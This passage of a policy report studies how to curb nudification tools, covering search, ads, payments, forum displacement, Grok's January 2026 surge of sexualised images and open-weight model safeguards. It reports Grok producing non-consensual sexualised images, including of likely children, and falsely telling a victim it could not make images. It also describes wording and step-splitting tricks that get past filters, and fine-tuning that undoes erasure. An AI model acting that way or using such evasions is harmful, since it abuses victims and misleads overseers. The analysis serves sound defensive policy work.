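Puglielli and Craanen searched for three common terms on Google, Yahoo and Bing, using a new account in Britain. Every search led to a nudification tool within the first 20 results, and Bing's top result was a tool all three times. In 2025, 47 American state attorneys general asked the three companies to steer users away from such results. The Institute's later searches still found routes to these tools on the first page of results from all three search engines.

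If a search company removed the tools' own websites from its results, people could still find the tools through many other pages. The top results include articles ranking the "best" tools, some on unrelated websites, such as one about crochet. Promoters also hide advertisements on sites that search engines trust. *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, a 2026 report by Patane for Graphika, describes PDFs promoting nudification tools on dozens of university and government websites, including Harvard Business School's. Search companies would have to remove the articles and documents too, and keep removing new ones as they appeared.

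When the Institute asked six AI chatbots for a list of nudification tools, all six refused. But one of them, Grok, also answers questions publicly on X, where Patane saw it name such services and link to them.

About half of the visits to the busiest sites come directly, so a search company has the most influence over people who have not yet found a tool.

### Advertisements under new names

Meta bans advertisements for nudification tools and announced a crackdown on them in June 2025. The Institute found that one advertisement ran more than 600 times on Facebook and Instagram in Britain between April and July that year. Indicator then counted at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 tools on Meta's platforms after 10 September, bringing its total for the year to more than 25,000.

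Patane's account of four advertising networks, active between August 2025 and March 2026, helps explain why removals had so little effect. One network used 20 Facebook pages to advertise ten web addresses with slightly different spellings, all leading to near-identical sites. The pages had invented names, stock or AI-made profile pictures and almost no other activity. The advertisements avoided explicit words, and some of the linked sites showed automated checkers a harmless version. Another network promoted four services, so it may have been working for hire.

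Removing such a page does little harm to its operator. The same is true of banning accounts on X, where about 45,000 accounts, most or all of them probably automated, promoted one service between April 2025 and February 2026. They posted about 74,000 times, an average of fewer than two posts each, so banning every account after its first post would have stopped less than half of the posts. Checking who is paying for an advertisement before it runs would probably do more, because a false identity is harder to replace than a page.

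Advertising seems to bring in only a small part of the traffic. Display advertisements accounted for 2.7% of visits to the ten busiest sites and social media for 3.6%, with YouTube and X the largest social sources. These shares are probably too low, because some advertisements pass through an intermediate page, which may make the visit look like a link from another website, and people who first came through an advertisement may later type in the address. Advertisements also reach people who were not looking for a tool, including teenagers.

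### Payments

Payments made through the logos on these sites often go through a cryptocurrency dealer. The Institute's automated survey found references to Square on 39 sites, PayPal on 20 and Visa on 19, but did not check whether these payment options worked. When a dealer handles the payment, the card company may see only a purchase from a business that has many other customers.

The 47 attorneys general also wrote to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and three other payment services, asking them to refuse sellers reported to them and to look for others themselves. A company that acts on such a letter can cut off the sites it serves directly. To reach the rest, it would have to press the cryptocurrency dealers to drop the same sellers.

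Telegram's in-app currency, which people buy through Apple or Google, is another substitute for ordinary card payments. At least four of the 28 sites accepted it, and the buyer's bank sees only an app-store purchase. One site with over a million estimated monthly visitors accepted 12 cryptocurrencies and recruited people to take payments through their personal accounts and pass the money on. The effort operators put into these arrangements suggests that ordinary card payments are worth a lot to them.

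Cutting off payment would not stop every picture. Most sites offer between one and five free pictures, so a classmate who wants a single fake may never need to pay. The measure works mainly by reducing the operator's income, which pays for computing and promotion. Some services give promoters up to half of what each customer they bring in spends, according to an article by the same research team for USENIX, the computing association. One service claims to have paid its promoters $2.6 million, a figure Patane could not verify. With less income, it would have less to offer them.

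A business can keep operating after it loses card payments. The model-sharing site Civitai turned to cryptocurrency after card processors withdrew in May 2025. Neither Civitai nor any researcher seems to have published how many customers stopped paying.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent. MrDeepFakes closed on 5 May. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the vote and the closure as one event and asked whether activity on other forums fell.

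The researchers used the synthetic control method because a whole forum may grow or shrink for unrelated reasons, which could make a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. The method builds a stand-in for the topic of interest from the mix of other topics on the same forum that best matched it before the event. If the two diverge afterwards, the gap is the estimated effect.

In this invented example, a forum has a section for fakes and two ordinary pornographic topics, X and Y. A mix of 60% X and 40% Y exactly matches the fakes section before the event.

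| Week | Posts on X | Posts on Y | Stand-in (0.6 × X + 0.4 × Y) | Posts of fakes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, before | 100 | 200 | 140 | 140 | 0 |
| 2, before | 120 | 180 | 144 | 144 | 0 |
| 3, before | 110 | 220 | 154 | 154 | 0 |
| 4, after | 100 | 210 | 144 | 174 | +30 |
| 5, after | 110 | 190 | 142 | 182 | +40 |

After the event, the gap between the fakes section and its stand-in averages 35 posts a week. To see whether chance could produce such a gap, the researchers repeated the calculation for each ordinary topic, as if the event had concerned that topic. They compared each topic's gap after the event with how badly its stand-in had fitted before. If the fakes section shows the largest change among the 27 topics, the probability of that happening by luck is 1 in 27, or 3.7%.

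### Three forums over 48 weeks

The data cover 1 November 2024 to 30 September 2025, including 23 weeks after the House vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro do not name two of the three forums, to avoid sending them visitors. Forum A has a section for fakes of well-known people. Forum B lets users label their posts "AI-generated", "Fakes" or "Celebrities". The third is a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people ask others to find or make sexual pictures. The researchers read 1,000 randomly chosen opening posts there and classed 86.1% as requests for synthetic intimate images. Most seemed to concern private individuals, often wives, girlfriends, colleagues or classmates.

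On forums A and B, they also counted newly active contributors, meaning people who had not posted in the previous two months.

| Forum and section | Weekly count | Average gap from the stand-in | Rank of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, fakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| A, fakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
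| B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

The rise on forum A is large for a section that averaged roughly 1,500 posts a week. The gap on 4chan is about a third of the board's average, but its statistical support is weaker. With only ten topics to compare, a topic has a 10% probability of ranking first by chance, so the result could not have met the usual 5% standard. The fall in celebrity posts on forum B may also be due to chance.

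None of the sections shows a clear, lasting fall. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure moved the activity elsewhere without reducing it. They point to a similar outcome in 2018, when two large American sex advertising sites closed after a new law and advertising on offshore sites grew within months.

### Did the closure cause the rise?

The evidence that activity did not fall is much stronger than the evidence that people moved over from MrDeepFakes. Nobody tracked individual users from one site to another. Over the 23 weeks, forum A gained about 2,560 more newly active contributors than expected, which is more than the 1,880 people who ever posted pictures or videos on MrDeepFakes. Some of MrDeepFakes' 650,000 registered users, most of whom never posted, may have started posting elsewhere, but much of the growth probably came from other sources.

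The timing supports the same conclusion. Activity on forum A rose above that of its stand-in in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users anticipated the new law or reacted to a British deadline for platforms on 16 March. They recalculated the effect from that date and found a similar gap of 763 posts a week. This shows that the rise was real, but an event in May cannot have started it.

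AI tools were also improving quickly in 2025. The stand-in leaves out any growth this caused because it was made from ordinary pornographic topics, which would not have grown as AI tools improved. If better tools alone would have added 900 posts a week on forum A, the observed gap of 737 would mean the vote and the closure reduced activity. If better tools would have added only 300, the two events might have added over 400. The study cannot show which is correct.

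The labels on forum B also make the counts harder to interpret. A picture labelled "AI-generated" may show an invented person, and a user might start giving that label to celebrity fakes, which could raise one count and lower another without any change in the number of pictures. An outage closed all of 4chan from 14 to 25 April, just before the vote, so some of the later posts may be requests that people had saved up.

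Because the study treats the new law and the site's closure as one event, it also shows only their net effect. The law might have frightened some people into stopping while the closure pushed others onto forums A and B. Platforms did not have to remove reported images until May 2026, nearly eight months after the data end, and the researchers saw no sign that the three forums were taking pictures down. The study therefore tested only the announcement of a law and the loss of one site, and cannot show what enforcement would do.

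The closure may also have come too late to slow newcomers much. According to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of 4chan, losing a forum full of instructions would have mattered more in its early years, when only skilled users could use the face-swapping software.

### Repeated and coordinated withdrawal

MrDeepFakes lost only one supplier, and no study has tested whether many suppliers acting together would achieve more. The argument that they would is based on operators losing some customers each time they move.

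If 20% of a site's regular visitors failed to find it each time a closure forced it to change address, about 33% (0.8⁵) would remain after five closures. New visitors can make up the loss if search engines and advertisements keep bringing them in, so closures work best when search and advertising companies act at the same time as the host.

Repeated removals alone are not enough to stop nudification services. Telegram has removed nudification bots for years, usually after journalists report them, but replacements appear quickly. Some bots' descriptions tell users where to go if the bot disappears. Meta's removals of advertising pages have had similar results. Bots and advertising pages are easier to replace than a payment route or years of archived material. MrDeepFakes never had to choose a new host because it had also lost its data.

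Joint action is practical because a few companies serve many of the sites. The Institute argues that a few decisions by companies such as Cloudflare, Namecheap and Google could disrupt a large share of the sites, but that operators would move unless the companies coordinated. Suppliers could share the addresses of confirmed nudification sites, much as platforms share hashes. They could also act against all of an operator's addresses at once, since an operator with nine addresses can send visitors to the other eight if a content delivery company closes one.

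A content delivery network usually hides the address of the server that runs the site. When the network withdraws, that address may become visible, so victims or researchers can find out which host to contact. Getting the network to withdraw is therefore a useful first step even if the site soon returns.

For a victim in a country with weak enforcement, the companies that serve a site may be the only ones worth approaching. Forum A's infrastructure seems to lead to Belize, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no formal way to request a picture's removal. A victim cannot force the forum to respond, but it uses registrars and other companies that may have stricter rules. However, the forum rotates among these companies, so one company's refusal would have little effect.

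Suppliers have been slow to drop these services. In the two weeks after the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed, ten nudification services still had a presence on platforms such as Apple, Google, Meta, Telegram and X, according to Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video*. Some of the demand could move to human sellers. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* found 593 listings for AI-made sexual content on the freelance site Fiverr, and 74.9% of the sellers had joined in 2025. None of the evidence shows that their buyers came from closed websites. Most of the listings broke Fiverr's rules, so the company could remove them without waiting for a law.

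Suppliers would also make more mistakes if they withdrew service more widely. Some of the 181 sites are general image editors whose owners never installed a filter, and suddenly cutting off their hosting would also hurt honest customers. A supplier could give such a site a short deadline to block sexual edits and close the account only if the owner ignores it. An operator who advertises undressing women cannot blame a missing filter, and a warning would mainly give them time to move the site.

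## How well do filters work on image models that a company runs itself?

A company that runs an image model on its own servers can refuse to make the picture, while hosting companies and search engines can only make a nudification tool harder to reach. If the classmate sends the student's photograph to a mainstream chatbot and the filter works, there is no fake to hash, report or take to the police.

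The most closely studied failure involved Grok, X's chatbot, whose users made millions of sexualised pictures in under two weeks around New Year 2026. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, owned both X and Grok at the time and has since merged with SpaceX.

### Five places to stop a picture

| Layer | What the company can check | Abuse it misses | Honest use it can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the request | The user's words | A sexual request in innocent wording | A nurse asking for a drawing of a breast examination |
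| Checking the uploaded photograph | Whether it shows a real person, and roughly how old | A real person whom the software takes for a drawing | A woman editing her own beach photograph |
| Inspecting the result | The finished picture | A harmful picture without nudity | A classical nude or a surgical illustration |
| Limiting accounts | Repeated attempts by one user | Someone who succeeds at once or has many accounts | An artist whose requests keep setting off the filter |
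| Keeping records | Who made which picture | Everything at the time, since records only help afterwards | Nothing, but the company stores more private data |

A chatbot's refusals depend on its instructions. According to a complaint that FindLaw describes, Grok was instructed to "assume good intent" by users, in instructions published in November 2025. The complaint also alleges that people often used Grok's image tools through companies that had licensed them. Those companies deal with the users, so xAI may not know who is making a request.

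Software cannot judge consent, so the safest rule is to refuse revealing edits to any photograph of a real person, even when users say they are the person shown. An earlier xAI image app made real photographs harder to use, according to a letter from the Consumer Federation of America (2026), an American consumer group. The Grok account on X later edited images to undress people when users asked it to.

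Account limits catch repeated attempts, which the other checks miss because they look at one request at a time. Michigan Public (2026) describes a lawsuit in which a woman alleges that her stepfather used Grok to generate about 7,000 sexually explicit images. If that is true, suspending accounts after even a hundred suspicious images would have prevented most of them.

A company's records matter once a victim comes forward. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) describes a woman suing xAI who asked Grok about a fake image of her. Grok replied that it had not made the image and could not make images at all. Chatbots are unreliable about their own past actions, so only the company's logs could show whether Grok made it. US law also requires companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, which has said that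 xAI's reports almost always lack key information, making more than 90% of them useless (Harrison Dupré, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, 2026). xAI can identify a user when it wants to, and in July 2026 it sued one over sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, 2026).

### Grok at New Year

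In late December 2025, X let people edit pictures by replying to a post and telling the Grok account what to change. Grok posted the result publicly under the original. On 31 December, Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and use rose sharply. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million pictures from the account in the nine days to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

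Users did not need any tricks to get sexualised pictures from Grok. In *Grok Unleashed*, a study for AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and 20,000 pictures that it made between 25 December and 1 January. Simple commands to put a woman in a bikini were common. Several teenage girls had posted photographs of themselves with a harmless request, such as to appear as a ballerina. Men then replied asking for sexual versions, and Grok produced them. Public figures appeared in only 6% of the pictures, so most of the people in them were probably ordinary users.

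In November 2026, X's safety team gave a different explanation, saying that people who tried to make such material had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". That may be true of some users of Grok Imagine, the company's separate image and video generator, but it does not explain what happened with public requests on X, where Grok carried out plain instructions.

### Counting the pictures

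Of the four groups that counted sexualised pictures, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, produced the highest estimate. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's figures. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) includes the researcher Genevieve Oh's count.

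| Who counted | Dates | Pictures examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised pictures of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000, drawn at random | Men, women or children in a sexual position, in revealing clothing including swimwear, or covered in suggestive fluid | 65%, or 3.0 million of 4.6 million |
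| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Pictures the Grok account posted | Sexually suggestive or nudifying | About 6,700 an hour |

All the groups that described their method used AI models to sort the pictures. Conger and colleagues then checked a selection by hand, as did Bouchaud. Random error is small in samples this large, less than one percentage point either way for CCDH's 65%. The gap between 41% and 65% comes mostly from definitions, because Conger and colleagues counted only women and aimed to be conservative.

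Neither figure is strictly a count of synthetic intimate images. Under CCDH's definition, Musk's bikini picture of himself would be one of the three million. The counts also don't measure consent, although Bouchaud found a strong hint that many people had not given it. Of the replies that called on Grok, 97.5% came from someone other than the post's author. That figure covers all requests, including ordinary questions, and at least a quarter were for pictures.

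The numbers for children are much less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised pictures of likely children in its sample and scaled this up to about 23,000. Random error alone gives a range of 19,000 to 28,000. Bouchaud, checking by hand, found 30 pictures of girls and very young women in minimal clothing among 20,000. Applied to CCDH's total number of pictures, that rate would give about 7,000. But most of Bouchaud's sample predates the surge, and users may have asked for different things once it began.

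Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* gives Oh's 6,700 as a daily figure instead of an hourly one. Bloomberg's hourly figure is almost certainly right, since 6,700 an hour is about 160,000 a day, which is close to the average of 200,000 a day estimated by Conger and colleagues.

### What each restriction changed

On 8 January X limited Grok's picture-making to paying subscribers, but only in public replies to the chatbot. Free users could still edit pictures on X's desktop site or by pressing on a picture in the app (TechSpot, 2026). Conger and colleagues say the change cut the number of pictures significantly. According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), verified users made 22% of the pictures before the change and nearly all of them afterwards.

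On 14 January X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Channels TV's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) reports that X called its rule limiting image editing to subscribers an "extra layer of protection". On 15 January The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still alter a picture by clicking on it and typing a request. Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis after the announcement, but it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

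AI Forensics has the only before-and-after measurement. The share of pictures showing people in minimal clothing fell from around half in its first sample to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Most of that fall came before X announced its block. X may have switched the filter on early, or subscribers may have been requesting different kinds of pictures than other users. The data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

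As a rough estimate, if subscribers went on as before and nobody new signed up, the total number of pictures would drop to 22% of its old level. If the share in minimal clothing also fell from 50% to 10%, the number of such pictures would drop to 0.22 × 0.2 = 4.4% of its old level. New subscribers would make the true reduction smaller, but X probably still removed most of the sexualised pictures from its public feed within a week, which suggests that it could have done so at the start.

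The restrictions did not reach Grok's own app and website, where people were making content that showed full nudity and sexual acts. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Some pictures showed people who may have been children. Nobody knows how many pictures people made there, because outsiders cannot collect private ones.

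Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested Grok with clothed photographs of themselves and each other, along with invented stories in which the person pictured had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* reports that Grok made sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 requests (82%) between 14 and 16 January. In 17 of those cases the reporter had told it that the purpose was to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January Grok made sexualised pictures for 29 of 43 requests (67%). Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, so the second round is weak evidence of improvement.

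Of the 24 requests that failed, only seven returned a message calling the request inappropriate. Others produced no response, a generic error or a picture of somebody else. Some of the failures could have been technical faults, so the 33% refusal rate in the second round may overstate how often the filter blocked requests.

Five months after the restrictions, WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). So xAI had not removed all the existing images, some of which may be older than the restrictions. Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and related companies on 23 November 2026 over what they had told consumers about Grok's safeguards. Virginia says its investigators got inconsistent results when they tested Grok, according to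 Popular AI's *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026). The companies say they acted promptly to tighten protections, and the courts have not ruled.

### "In those jurisdictions where it's illegal"

A second rule in X's January announcement blocked users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", as quoted by DW. X did not list the jurisdictions, though Britain is one. Musk wrote the same day that the nudity Grok allowed for imaginary adults would also vary by region.

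The newsletter article *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes the two rules as a worldwide block on altered photographs and a local block on generated ones. X's own wording was narrower. The worldwide rule covered the public Grok account, but only the local rule covered the chatbot that people use privately inside X. Neither rule mentioned Grok's separate app or website.

The student may therefore have gained less than a woman in Britain. If the student's country is one of the many with no law against such pictures, the local rule does not apply there, though these are the countries that most need companies to act on their own.

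A location-based rule also depends on where the person making the picture is. If the student's country banned such images, the rule would stop her classmate but not a stranger in a country without such a law. The block on the public account protects her from both.

### Other chatbots

Reuters tried the same or nearly the same requests on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three refused every time, usually with a warning about consent. The restrictions on Grok were therefore well within what the industry could already do.

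A service that refused every request in a test this small could still produce many such images in everyday use. The Independent's account doesn't give the number of requests made to each rival, but if it was 98, as for Grok, a service that failed 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of refusing them all. A test of that size would rule out a failure rate like Grok's, but not one of 2%, which could mean thousands of pictures a day on a large service. Ding and colleagues note that WIRED had found people using both ChatGPT and Gemini to strip women in photographs down to bikinis. Those users presumably tried several times or worded their requests more carefully than the reporters did.

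The test, run in January 2026, covered only still pictures. The companies have since released new models, whose refusal rates may be higher or lower. Meta said its tools would not comply with such requests, and OpenAI said it had safeguards and monitored use closely. Neither statement included a failure rate.

### What 99% means

If users ask a large service for a million synthetic intimate images a day and its filter stops 99% of the requests, 10,000 still get through each day, or 3.65 million a year. A few thousand determined users could account for most of those, since users can try again after being blocked.

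If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a user who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one picture (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the service closes the account after five blocked attempts, the chance drops to about 5%, but a user who opens 20 accounts is back at 63%. An account limit therefore works only if opening a new account takes some effort, for example because each one needs its own phone number or payment card. Real attempts are not independent, because a user who finds wording that works can repeat it, so the company needs to find out quickly what got through.

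A stricter filter would block more harmless requests by mistake. Almost everyone who uses an image service wants something harmless, so even a low rate of mistakes affects many people. Suppose the service handles 100 million requests a day, of which 99 million are harmless. The rates below are invented.

| Filter setting | Abusive requests it stops | Abusive pictures made per day | Honest requests it refuses | Honest users' refusals per day |
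|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 95% | 50,000 | 0.1% | 99,000 |
| Middle | 99% | 10,000 | 1% | 990,000 |
| Strict | 99.9% | 1,000 | 5% | 4,950,000 |

At the middle setting, half of all refusals are mistakes. These would mainly affect a few kinds of user, such as a shop that sells swimwear, a patient who wants to see how she might look after breast surgery, or a student copying a Renaissance nude. If the company banned every picture that CCDH counted as sexualised, it would refuse ordinary holiday photographs.

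The trade-off is much milder for photographs of real people. The swimwear shop can use an invented model and the art student needs no photograph, so a service could apply a strict rule to uploaded pictures of people and a looser one to everything else, and still serve most honest users. It would still refuse the patient and the woman editing her own beach picture. The service could accept their requests if it asked for a live selfie and compared the faces, but it would then have to handle sensitive data, and a man who controls his wife's phone could make her take the selfie.

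### Getting round a filter

Some users describe a sexual picture without using sexual words. A filter that checks only the request will miss this, as will one that blocks the word "bikini" but not the names of other revealing clothes. Grok's images of people in leotards may have resulted from a gap of this kind. Checking the finished picture closes much of the gap, because sexual content is visible there however the user worded the request.

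Other users split an abusive edit into steps that each look harmless. The company can counter this by comparing the latest picture with the photograph the user first uploaded and judging the whole change. This takes more computing and requires the company to keep the earlier steps, at least for a while. It fails if the user does some of the steps on another service.

The last way around a company's filters is to use a different service, and no single company can prevent that. A man whose request ChatGPT refuses can still use a nudification website.

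The Grok surge suggests that many people make these pictures only when it is very easy, so they might not move to other tools if a filter stopped them. Nudification sites were already drawing tens of millions of visits a month in 2025, yet the number of pictures from Grok rose fourteenfold within days of Musk's post. If the people behind that rise had been determined, most of them would already have been using the websites. Some may have been, and may have turned to Grok because it let them humiliate a woman publicly in her own replies, which the websites could not do. Monthly traffic estimates for the nudification sites would show whether visits jumped in the second half of January, when Grok became stricter, but nobody seems to have made that comparison.

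### What reaches a victim elsewhere

Like a removal from the app stores, X's change to the Grok account applied in Lagos and Dhaka as well as London, and no victim or police force in those cities had to ask for it. X was under pressure from governments it could not easily ignore. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had opened investigations, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok for a time. Smaller countries benefit from that pressure but have no say in what X does next, and the company can loosen its filter at any time. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the British MP Jess Asato has asked a court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok.

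Outsiders would struggle to notice if the filter became weaker. The January counts were possible because Grok posted its pictures in public. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research on sexualised images by AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 for collecting data from X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January. A small test like the one Reuters ran needs no data from the company, only reporters who agree to appear in the pictures. A women's organisation in Pakistan or Nigeria could repeat it every few months.

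It would also fill a gap in the evidence. The Reuters reporters worked in the United States and Britain, and the vast majority of the posts Bouchaud collected were in English. Nobody seems to have published refusal rates for requests in Urdu, Bangla or Hausa. A filter that checks requests may be much weaker in those languages, while one that checks finished pictures should work equally well in all of them.

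Even a perfect nudity filter would miss some of the pictures that put women in danger. AI Forensics gives the example of using AI to remove a Muslim woman's hijab. A fake picture of a fully dressed Pakistani woman with a man would also pass. To stop such pictures, a company would have to refuse any edit that puts a real person in an intimate or compromising situation, and its staff would need to know what counts as compromising in places such as Karachi.

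## Can an image model that anyone may download be kept from making such images?

X could change what Grok would draw because Grok ran on the company's servers. The developer of an open-weight model loses that control on release, because every user has a copy. If the classmate runs such a model on his own computer, nobody else sees the student's photograph or his request, and no company can refuse the request or suspend his account.

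*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares two image generators from 2022. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers and filtered both requests and generated images. Researchers later got it to produce some sexual images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used it on a large scale to make synthetic intimate images of particular people. Stability AI let anyone download Stable Diffusion, which came with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for sexual images. The filter was separate from the model, so users could leave it out, and the company could not enforce its terms on users' own computers. Within months, communities were making sexual images with altered versions of the model.

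### How a few pictures teach a model one face

Altering a model means training it further. An image model first learns from a huge number of captioned pictures, by removing noise that software has added to them. By its release it can already draw faces, skin and light, so further training only has to teach it what makes one person look different from everyone else, and a small set of pictures is enough for that.

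Suppose one layer of a model is a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps this table fixed and trains two thin ones, of 1,000 by 16 and 16 by 1,000 numbers. The software multiplies the thin tables to get a full-sized table of corrections, which it adds to the original. The user trains 32,000 numbers instead of a million, so a home computer can do the work and the resulting file is small and easy to share.

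*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that many people who fine-tuned an image model to depict a real person used as few as 20 pictures. One online tutorial advertised the process as taking 15 minutes.

An abuser may no longer need a model variant trained on pictures of his victim. In early 2026, users of 4chan's request board were making fakes from a single photograph, using general variants that others had already trained on sexual pictures.

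### Leaving sexual pictures out of the training data

A developer can remove sexual pictures from the training data so that the model never learns to draw nudity well. Anyone who wants that ability must then add it through fine-tuning. Unlike a separate filter, this protection is part of the downloaded model.

Stability AI's releases are the best available test. The company trained its first models on largely unfiltered web images, filtered out adult content for version 2, and then appears to have included it again. Kamachee and colleagues counted the fine-tuned variants of each on Civitai, the largest site for sharing such models. The last column is calculated from the ratios they report.

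| Model | Released | Adult content in training data | Variants tagged as sexual | Other variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | August to October 2022 | Yes | 37,075 | About 75,700 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | From November 2022 | Filtered out | 186 | About 930 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | July 2023 | Not disclosed | 19,015 | About 27,600 |

Version 2 had 199 times fewer sexual variants than version 1, but it also had about 81 times fewer other variants. Most of the drop therefore happened because version 2 was unpopular in general. The share of variants that were sexual fell by much less, from about 33% to 17%, then rose to 41% for the XL model.

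The filter may have caused some of that unpopularity. Reddit users complained that version 2 could not produce sexual content, and one said people had abandoned it for that reason. If so, the filter worked as intended on version 2 but mostly sent users elsewhere, because version 1 was still available, and it gave the company a commercial reason not to filter again. The counts cover all sexual content, much of which shows invented people, so they are only a rough guide to abuse.

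The Chinese company Alibaba seems to have achieved less by filtering. Its report on the video model Wan has one sentence about removing sexual material from the training data, yet people widely use Wan to make sexual videos. Perhaps the filter missed a lot, or perhaps users restored this ability through fine-tuning. Outsiders cannot tell which, because Alibaba did not answer questions from Kamachee and colleagues. A better filter might help if the original was weak, but it would only give users more work if they retrained the model.

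### Erasing a concept, and making it hard to put back

If a developer has already trained a model on sexual pictures, it can try to remove the model's ability to make them. Researchers call this concept erasure or unlearning. In a typical method, the developer trains the finished model a little more, so that a request for a naked person produces roughly what a request for a clothed one would. This takes much less computing than training a new model on filtered data.

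Kamachee and colleagues review this research and conclude that most current methods are brittle. Unusual wording or brief further training on a few pictures can restore some of the erased ability, probably because erasure often weakens the link between a word and a kind of picture but leaves much of the model's ability to draw bodies intact.

Newer methods try to make retraining harder. Kamachee and colleagues describe GIFT, a 2025 method that resisted up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual pictures while still letting the model learn from harmless ones. In each step, the software shows the model a small batch of pictures and slightly adjusts the model's numbers. If each step took one second on a home computer, 2,500 steps would take about 42 minutes, and an eight-hour overnight run would complete 28,800. This much resistance might stop a beginner following a 15-minute tutorial, but not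 a patient enthusiast.

Protecting a downloadable model is also harder than protecting a hosted one because only one person has to break the protection. Once a skilled user has restored the missing ability and posted the altered file, even beginners can download it. The protection therefore lasts only until someone first breaks it, unless something limits how the altered file spreads.

There is little evidence that developers use these methods. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports for ten popular open-weight video models. None mentioned erasure or resistance to retraining, and none described testing whether the model became dangerous after fine-tuning. Five of the models had licences that banned intimate images made without consent, but users can ignore a licence. In April 2025, Arkansas gave developers a stronger reason to act with a law that lets its attorney general sue the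 maker of an image generator used to make a deepfake, if the generator lacked reasonable safeguards. Such a law may be hard to enforce against a developer in another country.

### What model-sharing sites allow

Altered models spread mainly through a few hosting sites, which can delete files and close accounts without the police. Hawkins and colleagues collected every model on Civitai up to December 2024 that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads. Despite the tag, some depicted people with small followings, including an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers. They also labelled by hand the variants of two popular model families on Civitai and Hugging Face, a larger site for AI models of all kinds. Of the 2,083 variants that depicted a real person, 96% depicted a woman.

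The researchers did not generate any pictures, for ethical reasons, so the study did not measure how many of these variants produce sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude". The true share of models that make such images is probably higher, because uploaders had a reason to avoid those words. Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, but its rule covered the sample pictures on a model's page, not what the model could make. An uploader could show a clothed actress on the page even if the model could make sexual images of her. Hugging Face had a stricter rule requiring the consent of the person depicted, but it still hosted almost 200 variants of real people.

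Civitai could enforce a rule when it chose to. It also banned realistic depictions of children, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to make them. The site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for child sexual abuse material. Uploading was concentrated, with one account posting 975 of the "Celebrity" models, so closing a few accounts would have slowed the supply.

Rules can fail without enforcement, as they did on Civitai's marketplace, where users could offer small payments for pictures or models they wanted. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. It identified 323 for depictions of real people, 289 of them women, and 24 were openly sexual. Civitai banned requests for real people in August 2024, but they continued. Ten of the 24 sexual requests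 lacked the site's standard notice telling users to keep depictions of real people non-sexual.

In May 2025, the model-hosting site Civitai lost its card payments and banned all models designed to depict real people. It cited payment companies and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, another hosting site, also restricted sexual and celebrity models under pressure from payment companies.

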